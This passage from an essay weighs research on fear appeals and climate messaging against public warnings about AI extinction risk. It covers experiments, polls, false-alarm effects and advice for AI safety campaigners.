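The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to both causes, argues that the same people promote both predictions of doom. It cites McKibben, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose "Doomsday Clock" covers climate change and AI as well as nuclear war. It says alarmists predict a catastrophe, demand government control and set a new date when the old one passes.

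There is some truth in this criticism. McKibben and Harari warn about both dangers, and some climate forecasters, such as Peter Wadhams, confidently predicted events by dates that passed without them. People who think governments should control more of the economy may also be too quick to believe in dangers that would justify it. But people who dislike regulation are tempted to dismiss such dangers too quickly, so we can't tell which side is right from its politics.

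The newsletter's main evidence is about jobs, and it cites Yale Budget Lab research that found no major disruption of the American labour market so far. That is a reasonable answer to Senator Bernie Sanders, whose committee warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, though the decade has barely begun. The research has almost no bearing on extinction, because a system could be dangerous whether or not it had already put people out of work. The article also calls the central claim about jobs "testable right now" and later calls the prophecy "unfalsifiable", but the same claim can't be both.

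The claim that one group promotes both fears relies on a selective list of prophets. Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky are known for their warnings about AI, while Guy McPherson is known for his warnings about climate change. 80,000 Hours urges people to work on AI risk but says humanity is "far from doomed" by climate change. Torres fears the effects of climate change but attacks the movements that spread fear of AI. Members of a single group would not spend so much effort arguing against each other.

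The evidence about climate change is separate from the evidence about AI risk, even when the same person warns of both. McKibben was right in 1989 that the world would warm, which is some reason to trust his judgement of experts but little evidence about AI.

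## What experiments show about warning people

A warning can be true and widely believed without changing much. Emissions kept rising for decades after Bill McKibben's 1989 warning. A smoker who hears a frightening talk about lung cancer may believe it but feel too hopeless to quit, or decide to quit and never do it. She may also decide that the speaker was exaggerating and ignore what he says next about her blood pressure. To find out whether a warning works, researchers have to measure belief, motivation, action and trust separately, but most studies measure only one or two.

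### How fear leads to action or avoidance

Many researchers who study frightening messages use the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, people in this model judge the threat and then their ability to deal with it. For example, a householder might read about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. She first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If she thinks her house is safe, she stops reading.

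If a homeowner reads a warning about radon and the threat seems serious and personal, she becomes afraid and considers what she could do. She tries to reduce the danger if she believes that a remedy would work (response efficacy) and that she can carry it out (self-efficacy). For example, she might believe that a fan under the floor would clear the gas and that she can afford one. If she thinks nothing would help, she tries to reduce her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the warning's author is a crank. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls these two outcomes danger control and fear control.

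It is harder to give people a sense of efficacy about a danger that one person can't remove. To use invented figures, suppose the householder is 90% sure she can pay for the fan and 95% sure it would work, which gives her about an 86% chance of solving her problem. Now suppose someone who fears AI considers writing to a legislator. He is 95% sure he can write the letter, but he thinks there is only a 2% chance that letters like his will lead to a treaty and a 60% chance that a treaty would work, which gives him about a 1% chance. Most people would notice the difference without doing the calculation.

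According to the model, "it's too late" is the worst possible message for prevention, because it combines the greatest threat with no remedy. Jem Bendell and Eliezer Yudkowsky both avoid this problem by changing the goal.

### What the health studies found

Researchers have tested frightening messages since the 1950s. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder one, a neutral one or none. The frightened groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour were closer to what the message recommended, by 0.29 standard deviations on average. This means the average frightened person was closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

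Messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy. Those without one still had a positive effect on average, so the results don't support the claim that fear without a remedy backfires. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, though the estimate was imprecise.

Effects vary widely around the average. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella on smokers' intentions, a more frightening message had no effect when it offered little efficacy (−0.01) but a large one when it offered a lot (0.81), as the model predicts. When Wurtele and Maddux urged women to exercise, however, the threat had its largest effect with no efficacy statement (1.42), though that comparison included only 40 people.

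*Threatening communication*, a stricter 2013 analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, supports the model more strongly. It included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. Raising efficacy had a larger effect (0.71), but only when the threat was high. Both analyses found that efficacy matters, but they differ on whether fear has any effect without it. Six experiments is a small sample. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but much of it was about attitudes and intentions rather than behaviour.

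Health organisations also disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Part of the problem is that few studies measure what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a flipchart with a frightening message led to no more tetanus vaccinations than a flipchart without one.

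These findings may not carry over to climate change or AI. Someone who stops smoking gets most of the benefit herself, whereas someone who stops flying shares it with the whole world. Doctors also agree that smoking kills, so a smoker has little basis for disputing the warning, while a reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can find eminent researchers who reject it. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for things they have to keep doing. Cutting emissions mostly requires continued effort. Signing a petition about AI is a single act, though a campaign for a treaty could take years.

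### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest direct test of climate messages, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They asked other researchers to propose messages and exercises, selected 11, and tested them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 11 or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

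Afterwards, participants rated their beliefs and their support for climate policies on scales from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a post about how much eating less meat and dairy could reduce emissions. Then they could do a tedious task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

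| Outcome | Most effective message or exercise | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer: up 2.3 points | No decrease on average |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future: up 2.6 points | No decrease on average, but a decrease among people who doubted climate change |
| Willingness to share the post | The gloomy message: up 12.1% | The same |
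| Trees planted | None beat the control text | A decrease |

Gloomy messages were very good at getting people to share them, even people who didn't believe in climate change, but bad at getting people to make an effort. A campaigner who judged messages by shares or views would keep choosing the gloomy ones. This is a reason to be careful about using the view counts of Jacob Coxon's posts to measure what they achieved.

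It is less clear why people planted fewer trees. They may have felt that a few trees were futile against so large a problem, as the extended parallel process model suggests. But the exercises that reduced planting were also the longest, so participants may have been running out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, some of the negative effects remained and five other exercises appeared to increase planting. A later study with the same task, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, reports that two kinds of message made people more willing to exert themselves. One of them makes climate change feel closer, an approach that had reduced planting in the 63-country test.

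Belief in climate change was already very high, at about 86 points, so most messages could add little. The experiment also measured effects within minutes, and nobody knows how long they last. It is still a useful check on experts' intuitions. In a linked study, behavioural scientists predicted how each message would affect Americans, but their predictions about tree planting were inaccurate.

Two years later, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), on which Vlasceanu was a senior author, tested how 17 messages and exercises affected political action among 31,324 Americans. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), participants could then sign up for newsletters, write to their representatives or donate money. The most consistently effective message, that acting together works and feels good, raised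 advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

This is the best evidence that campaigners should talk about efficacy, because the actions were close to what movements want. We can't tell from it which half of the message produced the effect. "Up to 10" is also the best result rather than the typical one.

### Dire messages, false hope and "too late"

A dire message could also backfire by making people doubt the danger. In their 2011 paper *Apocalypse Soon?*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer pointed out that many people believe the world is basically just. A warning that climate change will ruin the lives of innocent children contradicts that belief, and rejecting the warning may be less painful than giving up the belief.

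In one experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible predictions or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the terrible ending increased doubt about global warming. In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is just or that it isn't, then watched frightening videos about the climate. Those given the just-world sentences became more doubtful and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

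Journalists and campaigners have cited this paper for years as proof that doom messages don't work, but its evidence is too weak to prove that. With 45 people in two groups, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.84 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. The 63-country test didn't measure belief in a just world, so it isn't a replication, but its gloomy message did not reduce belief in climate change on average. It did reduce support for climate policy among doubters. The backfire may therefore be real for some audiences, but it doesn't seem to be general.

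In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding gave people either an optimistic or a pessimistic account of progress on emissions. The optimistic account motivated readers less than the pessimistic one because it made them feel less at risk and less distressed. It also didn't increase their sense that they could help. A message about efficacy has to tell people that their own effort would improve things, not just that things are going well.

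People who already think it is too late tend to do less, according to the survey of 50,000 people that Bendell's critics cited. A 2019 American study by Jennifer Marlon and colleagues distinguished kinds of hope and doubt. People who doubted that humanity would do enough, but thought it could, tended to support climate policy. Support was lower among fatalists, who thought the problem was beyond human control, and among the complacent, who expected God or nature to take care of it.

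These studies are surveys, so they can't show that fatalism causes the inaction, but they do support the distinction between pessimism and fatalism.

### What people make of AI warnings

The evidence about AI consists mostly of polls. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that 72% of people surveyed in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

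Those majorities are large, but people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. A question about developing something only when it is safe also leaves out what they would have to give up, such as cheaper services or faster medical research. And people may support regulation for reasons other than fear of extinction. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner who has begun following AI, cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% were worried about losing jobs to AI and 27% about AI that goes rogue, which ranked last among the listed concerns.

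A poll of what worries people doesn't show which warning would move them, though the climate campaigner takes it as a reason to talk less about extinction. People may worry less about rogue AI because few have heard a good explanation of it. The subject of a warning also affects what supporters ask for. Someone who joins because he fears for his job may be satisfied with retraining and a generous redundancy payment, neither of which would stop a superintelligence.

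There are fewer experiments on warnings about AI. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the study can't show whether a warning about extinction makes voters call a legislator or trust later warnings less.

To answer that, researchers could give different groups an extinction warning alone, the same warning with a specific remedy, or a warning about jobs with that remedy. They could vary whether the speaker is a company employee, a former employee or an academic. Then they would have to offer participants a real action, such as writing to a legislator, ask how much they trusted the speaker, and ask again some months later.

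Who is speaking probably matters a lot. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was far more persuasive when he argued for more powerful prosecutors than when he argued for weaker ones. People give weight to speakers who seem to be arguing against their own interests. Coxon, who left a well-paid job, should benefit from this. A chief executive who warns that his own product could kill everyone might benefit too, unless the audience suspects he is advertising the product's power.

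### False alarms, uncertainty and advocacy

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false. People there had apparently learned not to take shelter. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths.

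Forecasters should still sometimes warn people when they are unsure. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, observes that an emergency room accepts a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. If missing a real disaster is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. At a chance of exactly 1%, 99 warnings in 100 would be false, so a sensible warning system for very bad events will look wrong most of the time.

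Stating the probability is one way to keep a warning credible. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided each day whether to salt the roads before a possible frost. They followed advice more often and made better decisions when it included the chance of freezing. Somebody who hears "10%" also has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens than somebody who hears "we are all going to die". The benefit is limited for extinction, since nobody can check the figure.

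Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that admitting uncertainty, which scientists sometimes worry will make people distrust them, only slightly reduced readers' trust in the figures and in their source. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words rather than numbers. A range like "between 2.5 and 4°C" is therefore safer than "there is some uncertainty about this".

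But admitting uncertainty seems to increase trust only up to a point. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues showed Americans a scientist's forecast of sea-level rise. Adding a best and a worst case increased trust, but the gain disappeared if the scientist also admitted that storms made the full consequences impossible to predict. This is a problem for AI researchers, whose honest position is often that nobody knows. They can give a range, but the range for the field as a whole would cover almost every possible answer.

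Scientists also worry that recommending a policy will damage their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. Some versions only reported a finding, while others urged action on climate change in general or supported a specific policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. One statement in favour of a policy doesn't appear to ruin a scientist's reputation, though people might react differently to a real scientist who campaigns for years.

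A speaker's private conduct may matter more. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found in 2016 that people thought much less of a climate researcher's advice on saving energy if he used a lot of energy himself. Similarly, an audience may want to know whether someone who predicts extinction is saving for retirement. The answer is a poor test of the forecast, as the arithmetic of saving shows, but it could still affect whether anyone listens.

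### How good is the climate movement's advice?

Climate campaigners have begun to share lessons from their mistakes with AI safety groups. Felix de Simone, who worked in environmental policy before joining PauseAI US, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to trust industry or let it set the terms of debate, and that AI campaigners must avoid becoming identified with one political party. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that the climate movement relied too much on facts and fear, talked too little about daily life and treated a temperature target as a cliff edge. By contrast, the writer Erik Hoel recommended in 2023 that AI campaigners copy the "panic, lobbying, and outrage" that he believed had worked for climate activists.

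| Advice | How it does against the evidence on climate and health |
|---|---|
| Name an action that people can take | Supported |
| Never use fear | Contradicted for health messages and for sharing information |
| Spread panic | Supported for getting attention; contradicted for getting effort or winning over doubters |
| Connect the danger to people's own lives | Supported for belief, but not for effort |
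| Warn people about the industry's framing | Supported where experts largely agree |
| Stay out of party politics | Supported for trust |
| Avoid a single cliff edge | Untested |
| Talk about adapting as well as preventing | Supported, in that it seems to do little harm |
| Don't count on a crisis to bring change | Untested |

None of these grades comes from experiments on AI, so for AI warnings all nine are hypotheses, some of them better founded than others.

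A good experiment supports the advice about industry. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. This raised participants' estimates of the consensus by about 20 points, but a misleading petition from supposed sceptics wiped out the gain. Participants who first read that some groups use misleading tactics to create an impression of disagreement kept about a third of the gain, and those who also read what was wrong with the petition kept about two-thirds.

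AI campaigners can't copy this directly, because AI researchers really do disagree. De Simone compares AI companies with Exxon, which played down what its own scientists knew about fossil fuels, but the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly warned about extinction. He wants people to distrust the idea that some of these companies are the "good guys". Lobbying offers a stronger parallel. Leading the Future, a network of political funds, started in 2025 with over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Its backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

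The clearest evidence on party politics comes from the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. Floyd Zhang later surveyed 4,260 Americans and told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them asked to see its articles on vaccines. Biden supporters trusted it hardly any more than before. An endorsement may therefore lose trust among the candidate's opponents without gaining much among supporters. Staying neutral is hard, though, because a campaign can't choose who supports it, and once a party's leaders adopt its position, many of their opponents will reject it for that reason alone.

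For years climate campaigners avoided talking about adaptation because they feared people would take it as permission to keep burning fuel. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". But when Amanda Carrico and colleagues had people read about adaptation, in a study published in 2015, they found little sign that it weakened support for cutting emissions. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, make a similar case for preparing society for advanced AI, arguing that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as more developers are able to build them. Better defences against cyberattacks would help in many lesser disasters, though Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no amount of preparation helps against a superintelligence.

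Researchers probably can't run experiments on crises. The campaigner points out that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistani floods of 2022 did not bring change in proportion to the problem. The essay takes its explanation from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. American drug law is a partial exception. In 1962, within months of learning that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. There was no mass movement, but Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on a bill for years. This suggests that AI campaigners should have detailed proposals ready before the next incident, whether or not they can organize mass protests.

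Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes a mass movement for AI safety, fears that a broad coalition would end up promoting misguided policies. The experiments show how to persuade more people to act, which is useful only if the action is good, but they don't test whether such a coalition would promote good policies.

### Saying what you believe

One objection to this advice is that a researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone should perhaps say so and let people react as they like. Patients expect a doctor to tell them the truth about a tumour, even if it depresses them. Also, if a speaker chooses her forecasts for their effect, people have reason to discount them, even when she is right.

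In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists who talk to the press have to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both." Opponents of climate policy quoted the first remark for decades, usually without the second, as proof that climate scientists exaggerate.

The Challenger disaster, which Price compares with AI, supports plain speaking. The night before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and their own managers overruled them. The warning did not persuade them, but Boisjoly's job was to report the danger, and he would have kept quiet if he had said only what the managers would accept.

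The objection is right about forecasts. If the evidence supports 50%, an experiment showing that people respond better to 10% is no reason to say 10%. But someone giving a warning also has to choose examples, decide how long to spend on the remedy, and say how sure she is. She can use the experiments to make those choices without saying anything false, just as a doctor can tell a patient the truth about a tumour and then explain the treatment.

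How much this helps depends on what the speaker believes. Yudkowsky and Soares can end a terrifying message with a remedy they think would work, an international halt, though they can't honestly promise that it is likely. In 2018, Bendell had no remedy to offer readers who wanted to prevent collapse. He could only tell them what would still be worth doing afterwards, and nobody has tested whether that is enough to keep strangers reading.
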